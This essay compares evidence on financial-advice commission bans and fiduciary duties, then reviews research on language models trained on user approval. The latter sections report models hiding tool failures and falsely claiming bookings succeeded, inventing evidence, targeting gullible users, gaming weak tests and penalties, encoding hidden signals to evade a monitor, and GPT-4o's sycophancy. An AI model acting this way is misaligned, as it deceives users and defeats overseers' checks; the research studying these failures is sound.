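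Opponents of commission bans argue that people with small savings will lose access to advice. Suppose an adviser spends £250 worth of time on a client who invests £10,000. A 3% commission brings him £300, and the client never sees a bill. After a ban, he has to bill her at least £250. She may refuse, even though the commission would also have come out of her money. An adviser with richer clients may then stop seeing people like her.

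Evidence from the UK gives this argument some support. The *Financial Advice Market Review* (2016), by the Treasury and the FCA, reported that the share of retail investment products sold without advice rose from about 40% in 2011–12 to about two-thirds in 2014–15. Several large banks had also stopped advising most ordinary customers. However, Europe Economics found little evidence that advice had become much less available, and most advisers said they could take on more clients. In later FCA surveys, the share of adults who had recently received regulated advice rose from 6% in 2017 to 8% in 2020. But those surveys began more than four years after the ban, so they cannot show how many people lost their advisers when it started.

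Losing an adviser does not always make a saver worse off. Some of the advice that disappeared came from bank branches with sales targets like those at Lloyds. Someone who buys a cheap index fund online instead may do better, while someone who leaves all her savings in cash for thirty years will probably do worse. The number of people who receive advice is therefore a poor measure of harm, and it would be more useful to know what people without advisers did with their money.

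Australia's ban became compulsory in July 2013, but left some older commissions in place for years. Many advisers also still worked for companies that made the products they recommended. ASIC's *Vertically Integrated Institutions and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) examined five of the largest such groups. Other companies' products made up 79% of the lists advisers could choose from, yet 68% of clients' money went into the groups' own products. In 75% of the client files ASIC checked, advisers had not shown that they met their duty to act in the client's best interests. About 10% of the advice was likely to leave the client significantly worse off.

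These figures show that advisers can steer clients towards their employer's products without earning a commission on them. But they do not show whether advice improved after the ban, because ASIC's earlier shadow-shopping study used different clients and methods. The British evidence is better on this question because it tracks sales of the same kinds of product over time.

### A duty to put the client first

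A fiduciary duty can leave commissions in place, but it makes bad advice riskier for the adviser and his firm. Courts in only some US states hold brokers to this duty. Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi (2019), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, used this difference between states to study sales of deferred annuities, which build up savings before paying an income.

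They compared counties on either side of state borders, where clients and local economies are likely to be similar. Registered investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty in every state, so their sales help show whether the two sides of a border differ for some other reason. The duty raised risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points a year. On $100,000 that would otherwise grow at 5% a year, this adds about $3,900 over ten years.

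Returns could rise without any broker giving better advice, because the cost of complying with a stricter duty might drive some firms out of the market. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi modelled both firms leaving and brokers changing their advice, and found evidence that the duty directly improved advice. Their result concerns annuities and might differ for products where bad advice is harder to prove in court.

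In 2016 the US Department of Labor issued a rule that would have held brokers to a fiduciary standard when they advised on retirement accounts. In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, Mark Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang (2022) studied how the rule affected variable annuities, which are retirement products whose value depends on investments. Insurers typically paid brokers more for selling annuities with higher expenses, and sales were about five times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. After the rule was issued, sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52%, and insurers made relatively more low-expense ones available.

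Much of this change came from firms preparing for the rule, because a court struck it down in 2018 before it had fully taken effect. Other developments in the annuity market could also have contributed, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one across state borders. Some clients may also have bought no annuity, or a product the rule didn't cover. Egan, Ge and Tang estimate that investors still gained overall under conservative assumptions, but the estimate depends on their model of what investors want.

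The insurers' response matters because many advisers sincerely believe in the expensive products they sell, as the Canadian records suggest. A duty of loyalty may not change these advisers' minds, but their clients can still benefit if it leads insurers to offer cheaper products.

### The US and EU rules in 2026

The Department of Labor tried again in 2024 with a rule that would have applied the fiduciary standard to one-time advice on moving savings out of a 401(k), a workplace retirement account. Moving these savings is often the largest financial decision a client makes. A broker who persuades a client to move $300,000 into an annuity with a 5% commission earns $15,000.

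In March 2026, two federal courts in Texas vacated the Department of Labor's 2024 Retirement Security Rule (Simpson Thacher, *DOL Vacates the 2024 Retirement Security Rule*, 2026). The department then restored a five-part test from 1975 and said it would not write a replacement (Bloomberg Government, *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed*, 2026). Under that test, an adviser is a fiduciary only if he gives advice regularly and meets other conditions, so a one-time recommendation will often fall outside it. The notice removing the 2024 rule took effect on April 20 (Congress.wiki, *Retirement Security Rule*, 2026).

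Brokers still have some duties to these clients. InvestmentNews' *Texas court tosses Biden-era DOL fiduciary rule* (2026) reports that the ruling left in place the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, which covers brokers' recommendations of securities, and the states' best-interest standards. In practice, these duties differ from fiduciary duties partly in how they are enforced. Advisers who count as fiduciaries under the federal retirement law risk lawsuits if they fail to meet its high standards of prudence and loyalty, according to Bloomberg Government's *401(k) Advisers See Clarity for Now in Fiduciary Rule Rollbacks* (2026).

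The EU prohibits advisers who call themselves independent from keeping commissions on investments, but other advisers may accept them under certain conditions. In 2023 the European Commission proposed extending the ban to sales made without advice. EU negotiators left this out of their provisional agreement in December 2025 and instead chose stricter tests of whether commissions and product costs are justified. Individual countries can go further, and the Netherlands has its own commission ban.

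### Commissions that rise with the customer's interest rate

Bans on commission usually aim to stop advisers from recommending the wrong product. In British car finance, customers could get the right product and still pay too much for it. Car dealers often act as brokers for lenders, and many earned more when they charged a higher interest rate. The FCA calls these arrangements discretionary commission, because the broker could set or adjust the rate.

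For example, a customer who borrows £10,000 for four years pays about £1,490 in interest at 7% and £2,170 at 10%. Suppose the dealer earns a flat £300 for arranging the loan, and charging 10% instead of 7% lowers the chance that the customer signs from 90% to 80%. The dealer would then lose £30 on average by charging the higher rate. If the lender also gives him half of the extra £680 in interest, he earns about £240 more on average by charging 10%. He can do this without recommending a different loan or lying about this one, as long as the customer doesn't know a lower rate was available.

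The FCA banned discretionary commission in car finance from January 28, 2021. It had forecast that the ban would save customers £165 million a year, according to *FCA crackdown on car finance commission to save customers £165m a year*. The FCA's *Consumer Redress Scheme for Motor Finance Technical Annex 1* (2025) later estimated the effect of these commissions in two ways.

In one analysis, the FCA compared about 228,000 loans from the two years before the ban. It matched loans with discretionary commission to loans with a flat fee, using the customer's credit score, the size and length of the loan, the condition of the car and other details. It then compared their annual percentage rates (APRs), which measure the yearly cost of a loan including fees.

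| Commission arrangement | APR compared with similar flat-fee loans |
|---|---|
| Dealer starts from a maximum rate and earns less if he lowers it | 20–22% higher |
| Commission is on a scale that rises with the interest rate | 21–24% higher |
| Dealer starts from a minimum rate and earns more if he raises it | No significant difference |

These are percentages of the APR, not percentage points. An average loan under the first arrangement had an APR of 9.8%, and the FCA estimates that a flat fee would have brought it down to about 8%. The third arrangement gave dealers much the same incentive, so its result is surprising. The FCA's explanation is that few brokers still used it, and that their loans were too different from flat-fee loans for a fair comparison.

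The matched estimates held up in several further checks, but the FCA could not observe how hard each customer was willing to bargain. It assumed that good and bad negotiators were spread fairly evenly across the commission arrangements, apart from differences linked to things it could measure, such as credit scores. If dealers on discretionary commission attracted customers who haggled less, the estimates would overstate the effect of the commission.

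The other method was a difference-in-differences comparison around the date of the ban. The FCA compared personal loans, which the ban did not cover, with car loans from lenders that had used discretionary commission. Relative to personal loans, the average APR on car loans fell by 1.76 percentage points, about a fifth of its previous level. But after the FCA adjusted for seasonal patterns, the fall shrank to 0.64 points, or about 7%.

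Both figures are statistically significant, but there are reasons to doubt them. APRs on the two kinds of loan had not consistently moved in parallel before the ban. The ban also came during the pandemic, which may have affected the two markets differently, and the FCA had to work out the interest rates on personal loans from their repayments. The FCA treats the comparison only as supporting evidence and does not use it to calculate compensation.

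After the ban on discretionary commission, dealers moved to other kinds of commission. According to the FCA's *Motor Finance Consumer Redress Scheme Technical Annex 1* (2026), 58% of sampled agreements had discretionary commission before the ban and none did afterwards. The share with flat fees rose from 25% to 52%, and the share with other permitted commissions rose from 7% to 22%. Customers do not seem to have moved to personal loans in large numbers.

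A flat fee stops the dealer from gaining by raising the rate on a particular loan, but he can still favour lenders that pay larger fees. The FCA tested for this by comparing the average commission that each lender paid each broker with the average cost of the loans. Across all flat-fee loans, an extra £1 of commission went with about £0.60 more in borrowing costs, but this link was not statistically significant. The link was stronger among loans with unusually large commissions. Above 9.1% of the amount borrowed, each extra £1 of commission went with £1.77 more in borrowing costs. Some of these loans may have gone to riskier customers, who require more work from the broker and pay higher rates anyway.

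A dealer who earns less from the loan might also offer a smaller discount on the car. The loan data would not show this, so a fall in APR may overstate what customers saved.

### Compensation for past car loans

The ban did not help people who had already borrowed. In March 2026 the FCA set up a scheme to compensate customers whose lenders had failed to disclose important information about commission between 2007 and 2024. About 12.1 million agreements are eligible, and the FCA expects customers to receive £7.5 billion, according to its analyst briefing, *Motor finance redress scheme* (2026). *Car finance payouts pushed back to 2027* (Ingham, 2026) gives an average payment of £829.

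Most of these customers would receive the average of the broker's commission and their own estimated loss, plus interest. If the commission was £600 and the estimated loss £900, the customer would get £750 before interest.

The loss estimate comes from the matched comparison of commission arrangements. If discretionary commission raised the APR by 20%, a loan at 12% would have had an APR of 10% with a flat fee. The difference of 2 percentage points is about 17% of the APR the customer paid. The FCA kept the 17% figure after adding more data for 2017–2021, and applies it to agreements from April 2014 onwards.

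Three lenders and a consumer group, Consumer Voice, have challenged the scheme in the Upper Tribunal. Lenders say that the FCA worked backwards to justify compensation (Norman, 2026, *FCA 'worked backwards' to justify car finance redress, say lenders*). In July 2026 the tribunal suspended parts of the scheme, so lenders do not have to calculate or pay compensation until the case ends. It delayed its hearing to allow expert evidence and to make the FCA disclose more about its calculations (Law360, *FCA Motor Finance Scheme Dispute Delayed To February 2027*).

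On November 26, 2026, the FCA admitted that it had put a small group of loans in the wrong category when it calculated the 17%. Wraight (2026) reports in *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors* that the correction should move the figure by less than one percentage point and change the average payment by less than £10. The error is small compared with the uncertainty about how well the FCA matched the loans. The FCA also asked Barclays to pause the settlement offers it had been making to its customers.

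The hearing is due to run from February 16 to March 3, 2027. If the tribunal upholds the scheme and nobody appeals, the FCA expects payments to begin in 2027 (Wraight, 2026, *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended*). If the tribunal overturns it, lenders will have to deal with complaints individually.

The lenders would pay this compensation, although the dealers chose the rates, in some cases nearly twenty years earlier. The scheme is therefore unlikely to have deterred those dealers, but it may make lenders more careful about how they pay brokers in future.

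### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the reforms by how strong the evidence is that the law caused a measured change. A reform with weak evidence may still have helped clients a great deal.

| Rank | Reform | Main strength of the evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fiduciary duty for brokers in some US states | Compares similar places on either side of a border | Covers only annuities |
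| 2 | India's disclosure rule for ULIPs (2010) | Recommendations changed within weeks | No group of agents whom the rule did not affect |
| 3 | US federal fiduciary rule (2016) | Large fall in sales of the most expensive annuities | Other changes in the market may have contributed |
| 4 | UK ban on discretionary commission in car finance (2021) | Two different methods suggest that customers paid less | The estimate around the ban falls by almost two-thirds after a seasonal adjustment |
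| 5 | UK ban on investment commissions (2012) | Sales moved away from products that had paid more | New qualification rules began at the same time |
| 6 | Australia's commission ban (2013) | Regulators checked client files after the ban | No comparable check from before it |
| 7 | India's ban on fund entry charges (2009) | Later events fit a move towards ULIPs | The order of events does not show how many sales moved |

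## Training language models on approval

Researchers can vary a language model's reward and hold everything else fixed, which isn't possible with most changes in the law. In the first such experiments, in 2024, models trained on approval learned to lie and manipulate. Researchers have since studied when models do this to all users and when they do it only to a few, and have tested several remedies.

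### Failures and errors that raters miss

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. They trained it in four settings on good and bad ratings from users simulated by other language models.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as return to drugs | To encourage it |
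| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | To hide the failure |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In the booking setting, users could not see the tool's error message, and they tended to give the model a bad rating if it mentioned the error. Over several rounds of training, the model stopped mentioning errors and often claimed that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, such as by bringing up the weather in New York, or kept asking for details as if there had been no error. This fits Lang and colleagues' theory about raters who see only part of the work.

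The original model did almost none of this. The training method finds new behaviour only by sampling answers at random, so it had to build on small differences between mostly harmless answers. Even so, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Google's Gemma 2 models changed in the same way. One of them has 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than three times as many as the Llama model.

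The researchers also had a model trained in the therapy setting write out its reasoning before answering. In this reasoning, the model almost always defended harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said, and it quite often proposed deceiving users for their own good. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at an answer, so it is weak evidence about intent.

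Simulated users may be easier to fool than people, so Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested their models on real evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements, and the students could run their own tests on the programs.

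| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general comparisons of chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The increases in the paper's summary, 24.1% for questions and 18.3% for programs, are in percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators accepted about 60% more of the wrong answers. They also approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers overall, although the models were barely more accurate. A developer who relied on these evaluators would have concluded that training had worked.

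The question-answering model learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Before RL, it sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The programming model learned to write code that was hard to read but passed the few simple tests evaluators usually tried. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set.

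Carelessness does not explain the result, because the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the cause was the reward, not RL in general.

### False claims and misleading sales pitches

A model may give a wrong answer because it lacks the right information. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separated ignorance from misreporting by controlling the information given to a shopping assistant. The customer wanted a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could see only the prices. The assistant had a table of each product's features, though some entries could be missing. The researchers compared a small Llama model before and after training on ratings that a simulated customer gave at the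 end of the conversation.

| What the assistant knew about the cheapest product | Said it had the feature before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To estimate what the model "believed", the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions about the products and measured the probability it gave each answer. Training left these beliefs largely intact, so the model had mostly stopped reporting them accurately. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims, and subtracted its absolute value from 1, giving a score of 0 if claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 if the two are unrelated. Training raised this score by about 0.29.

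Some misleading answers were literally true, as when an adviser praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its high risk. The researchers scored each purchase from −1, for a product without the requested feature, to 1, for the cheapest product that had it. A true but misleading answer lowered this score by about 0.49 before RL and by 0.89 afterwards, when it was more harmful than an unsupported claim. A filter that checked only for false statements would miss these answers.

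In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used a reward closer to assent than these satisfaction ratings were. Two small open models, Llama and Qwen, wrote pairs of pitches for Amazon products, and 20 simulated customers chose the pitch they preferred. The researchers trained each model on the winning pitches and, in a second method, also trained it to predict the customers' comments. Another language model then checked new pitches for misrepresentation.

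| Model and training | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading pitches before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, choices only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, choices only | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, choices and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The paper's summary reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. The 14% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The two figures come from different training methods. Training the Llama model on choices alone produced the 6.3-point gain in sales and raised misrepresentation by less than 6%.

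Under the same method, Qwen's misleading pitches increased by more than half but its sales barely rose, so it is doubtful that misrepresentation won customers over. Training may simply have encouraged more specific pitches. In one example, the original pitch for a watch case did not mention the material, but a trained model wrote that the case was silicone, which was not in the product description. Human participants noticed the Llama model's improvement, preferring its later pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

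El and Zou also trained the models to write social media posts. Training on both choices and comments raised Qwen's rate of disinformation from 1.7% to 4.8% but lowered Llama's from 7.8% to 5.5%, even though Llama's posts became more popular. Training on approval does not always increase falsehood. The effect was probably larger for the shopping assistant because the honest answer was often disappointing. A customer who wants 8K resolution is unlikely to be pleased to hear that no television on offer has it, whereas a product pitch can often be both attractive and true.

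### Targeting a few users or endorsing everyone

In their therapy setting, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users gameable, meaning that they rewarded bad behaviour, while the rest preferred sensible advice. Background notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the gameable users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could also learn to target gameable users when their notes did not call them gullible but differed from other users' notes in some other way.

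An example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose encouragement raises a gameable user's chance of giving a thumbs-up from 20% to 90%, and lowers anyone else's from 80% to 10%. If the model encourages everyone, the overall thumbs-up rate falls by about 67 percentage points. If it encourages only the gameable 2%, the rate rises by 1.4 points, and the reward includes no penalty to offset this small gain.

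A model can target gameable users only if it has some sign of who they are. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when there is no such sign. The researchers trained a small Qwen model to have supportive conversations with simulated users and based the reward on the users' emotional state at the end. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of these users from none to half, then tested the resulting models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault.

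The original model told 34% of at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong, without mentioning any fault of theirs. Training without validation-seeking users left this rate almost unchanged. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of these users raised the rate by 3 to 4 points, depending on which language model judged the replies. Asking for honesty hardly helped, as the rate rose by 11 points among at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong and by 13 points among those who didn't ask.

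The model can be pictured as giving each poster a score for innocence and endorsing everyone above a cutoff. The original model endorsed 61% of the posters who were not at fault and 34% of those who were. Lowering the cutoff without changing the scores might raise these figures to 77% and 52%. Zhang and colleagues found that the cutoff fell, while the model's ability to distinguish the two groups did not decline. Similarly, in Inderst and Ottaviani's theory, a larger commission lowers a salesperson's suitability standard.

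When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model mostly learned to target its endorsement at posters who sought validation. It endorsed at least 96% of them, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with at-fault posters who had other goals. Its endorsement rate for posters who asked for honesty still rose by 3 to 4 points.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the emotional reward was responsible by replacing it with ratings from a language model that did not know the users' goals. Endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty still rose by 13 points when the share of users seeking validation went from zero to half, compared with 17 points under the original reward. But the new rater could see how users reacted, so the users' goals could still have influenced its scores.

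Standard tests can miss both kinds of change. After training in which 2% of users were gameable, the therapy model scored no worse than the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Zhang and colleagues also found little change on common sycophancy and empathy tests. They recommend scoring replies to at-fault and blameless people separately, and including people who ask for honesty. By that measure, five of six publicly released models with similar training endorsed at-fault posters more than their original versions did. This evidence is weaker because those models also differed in other ways, and the researchers' prediction, made in advance for two of them, held for only one.

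Zhang and colleagues chose how many users wanted validation. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues looked for this preference in three public collections of human ratings. Overall, raters preferred the more agreeable answer slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The difference was often largest when the user was right, which means that much of it was not a preference for sycophancy.

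The collections gave different results when users made invalid moral claims. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, agreeable answers had a 23-point advantage. In Community Alignment, which recruits annotators from five countries to study differences in values, they had a 2-point disadvantage. This is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts encourage sycophancy more, but the collections also differed in their questions and instructions.

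A developer can also introduce sycophancy without any human preference for it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from a language-model judge. When the judge's instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than when the instructions played them down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

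### Experiments with real users

Han and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3 70B that differed only in how much weight training gave to the predicted chance that a user would react with a heart. Meta then randomly assigned real users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, or about 1.28 per thousand messages instead of 1. Its helpfulness score, from a reward model trained on annotators' judgements, fell by 16%. A version with a third of that weight received about 10% more hearts and scored 4% lower for helpfulness.

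The trained versions became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. They also said goodbye more often, because messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The share of such messages rose from 0.7% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes said goodbye several times in a row. This behaviour exploits the reward without misleading anyone. Han and colleagues did not report whether the model made more false claims. Their heart-predicting model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so it would have done little to discourage false claims.

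Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its programming model Composer on how customers respond to it and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes two ways in which the model learned to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it was not penalized for code it had not written. Wells Fargo staff similarly protected their scores by making unhappy customers unreachable.

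Cursor began counting the broken commands as failures and changed the reward for edits. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating easier to notice because they are trying to get something done. In one test on users, training made Composer's edits 2.3% more likely to stay in the code and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.1%. The argument is plausible for programming, where users soon find out whether the code works and keeping an edit is a fairly good sign that it helped. But a user who gets flattering advice about a family quarrel may never find out that it was bad.

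### Safety data, filters and penalties

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into each round of training. In the therapy setting this did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on public safety benchmarks, so a developer might wrongly conclude that the problem was under control.

The researchers then used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations in which the assistant had behaved harmfully. They tried giving it a simple instruction to look for harm, a longer set of written principles and a five-point scale. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was consistently best.

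In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to nudge users away from booking. A user who wrongly believes he has a ticket will find out by the time he reaches the airport, whereas one who decides against the trip may never learn that the tool had failed. Indian insurance agents similarly shifted to recommending other products when a disclosure rule covered only one.

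The filter failed for two reasons. In the booking and advice settings, it missed much of the harmful behaviour. In the therapy and politics settings, it detected most of the harmful behaviour, but the model learned to behave harmfully from borderline conversations that had passed. A stricter filter would remove more of these conversations, but would also discard more of the ordinary ones.

Penalties have also been unreliable. Zhang and colleagues penalised the model for endorsing users whose private goal was reflection or balanced discussion. Endorsement fell in some training runs and rose in others. This was not the exact penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived, so the result does not refute their theory. Zhang and colleagues suggest auditing the mix of users or adding some who reward the model for challenging them. This is easier with simulated users than with real customers, whose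 private wishes a company may not know.

Reducing the weight on user feedback is a simpler option. When Han and colleagues at Meta put less weight on hearts, they saw no repeated goodbyes, although single goodbyes still became more common. The lower weight also eliminated about two-thirds of the gain in hearts.

### Rating outcomes or approving steps

The shopping assistant misled customers because they rated it before learning whether the product was what they wanted. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) delayed the rating. A simulated customer talked to the assistant and decided what to buy. A language model then simulated the result, and the customer rated the assistant after learning whether the product met the requirement.

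When customers rated the assistant immediately, their satisfaction rose during training but their actual benefit fell below zero. Both rose when customers rated it after seeing the simulated outcome. An assistant rated immediately can raise its score by making the customer expect too much, but it has less to gain from this if the customer checks the expectation before rating. A simulation can help even if it is sometimes wrong, because the assistant's sales talk does not affect it.

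The researchers then tested versions of the assistant on 200 people, who shopped for imaginary products with a stated requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

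Immediately after the conversation, people were about equally satisfied with both assistants. A developer could not have told from these ratings alone which assistant was misleading customers. Similarly, ASIC could not have identified poor retirement advice by asking clients whether they were pleased.

It is easy to simulate whether a television has the right resolution, but much harder to simulate whether an annuity will suit a client in twenty years. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex situations will need better simulations. An assistant cannot use persuasion to change a simulator's wrong predictions, but training on them would still teach the assistant to give bad advice.

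Feedback on outcomes can also create a new problem if a model takes several steps and can influence how developers measure the outcome. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a different remedy at Google DeepMind. Ordinary RL adds up the rewards for all the steps in a task, so an early step can earn its reward by making a later one look good. Their method rewards each step with

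*r* + *A*,

where *r* is the step's immediate reward and *A* is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. What actually happens later does not count towards the reward for that step.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned points for correct tests, and later for code that passed them. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 1 point, and the code passes all the easy tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary RL adds the two rewards, giving 2 points for easy tests and 1.6 for thorough ones, so it favours easy tests. MONA leaves out the later reward when training the model to write tests, so both kinds earn 1 point and training doesn't favour easy ones. In the experiment, ordinary RL led to trivial tests and bad programs. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs.

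In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to approve them. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but ordinary RL taught the model to hide the information in its tone. It described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used the difference to decide. MONA prevented this using the same monitor.

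The hidden signals returned when Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's estimate with an outcome. They gave the rewritten application to a fixed copy of the model and rewarded the rewriting step if the copy made the right decision. They therefore argue that, for future systems more capable than people, foresighted approval will be safer than feedback given after outcomes.

The two sets of results are compatible. In the shopping simulation, the outcome score measured whether the customer got what she wanted, and the assistant could raise it only by helping her choose well. In the loan experiment, the outcome score rewarded discrimination, and the model could raise it through the wording it passed on. Outcomes are therefore a better reward than immediate approval only if they measure what matters and the model cannot influence them in unwanted ways.

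MONA also depends on approval, but the approval comes from an overseer who judges where a step will lead, rather than from a client who has just enjoyed the conversation. It cannot stop a model from misleading that overseer within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say that it does not solve sycophancy, which can occur in a single answer. It may also prevent a model from learning good strategies that people do not understand. They do not recommend MONA for current systems, for which they think better monitoring is more suitable.

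### Small models and simulated users

| Experiment | Model trained | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, and Gemma 2 up to 27B | Language models playing users |
| Wen and colleagues | Two models of 7B | Models of human judgement, or easy tests |
| Liang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B | A language model playing customers |
| El and Zou | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B | A language model playing customers |
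| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B | A language model playing users |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | A language-model judge |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Language models and automatic scores |
| Han and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | Real users' hearts, plus annotators' judgements |
| Jackson and colleagues | Composer | Real users' responses |

In this table, "B" stands for billions of parameters. Most of these models were small even by the standards of the time. A more capable model might recognise and refuse a harmful request more reliably, but it might also be better at working out what a particular user wants to hear. Experiments on models of 7 or 8 billion parameters cannot show which effect would be stronger.

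Simulated users respond as researchers instruct them to. In the advice setting, users who took up a harmful habit had a good experience and rated the model highly, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. Such experiments can show what training does when some users reward bad behaviour, but not how many real users reward it. The 2% result makes the exact number less important, if the model can recognise those users and training is thorough enough to exploit a small gain.

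Most of the conversations were also short. Williams and colleagues tried optimising over up to ten steps, but training was too unstable to produce more harm than with one or two. They expect better methods to make manipulation over long conversations more effective. But real users might catch more lies in a long conversation, and the experiments do not test this.

The evidence from people has a different gap. Wen and colleagues measured how often their models misled human evaluators, but those evaluators did not supply the training ratings. Meta and Cursor trained models on feedback from real users, but neither company reported whether its model had begun to deceive those users. A direct test would train a large model on real users' ratings and check its claims against the facts. Exposing people to a model that may learn to encourage drug use would be hard to justify, but a test on failed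 bookings, with a correction and refund at the end, would carry much less risk.

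## Released models under approval and sponsorship

The training experiments mostly used small models and simulated users. Evidence about models that millions of people use comes from an incident at OpenAI, which had trained such a model partly on users' ratings, and from tests in which researchers pose as customers of a chatbot whose instructions favour a sponsor.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

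On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts of the episode, reports that some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

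In its first account of the sycophancy, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its second, longer account, it described several changes, including the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past chats, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the problem, but it never estimated how much of the sycophancy came from that feedback.

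An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 3 on the main signal and 1 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 2 and 3. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer gets the higher total, 2.6 to 2.2. At 60%, the flattering answer does, 2.4 to 2.2, although the individual scores are the same.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI had used a reward based on thumbs-up data before. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, took the second account to mean that it had not, and called any use of such data "risky". But the first account describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a regular part of how the company shapes its models.

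OpenAI's tests before the release looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the model on a small number of users and judged the results partly by their thumbs-up ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used the model. These measures captured much the same approval as the new training signal, so a flattering model would probably do well on them. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users liked it. Wells Fargo's chief executive had relied on customer surveys in much the same way.

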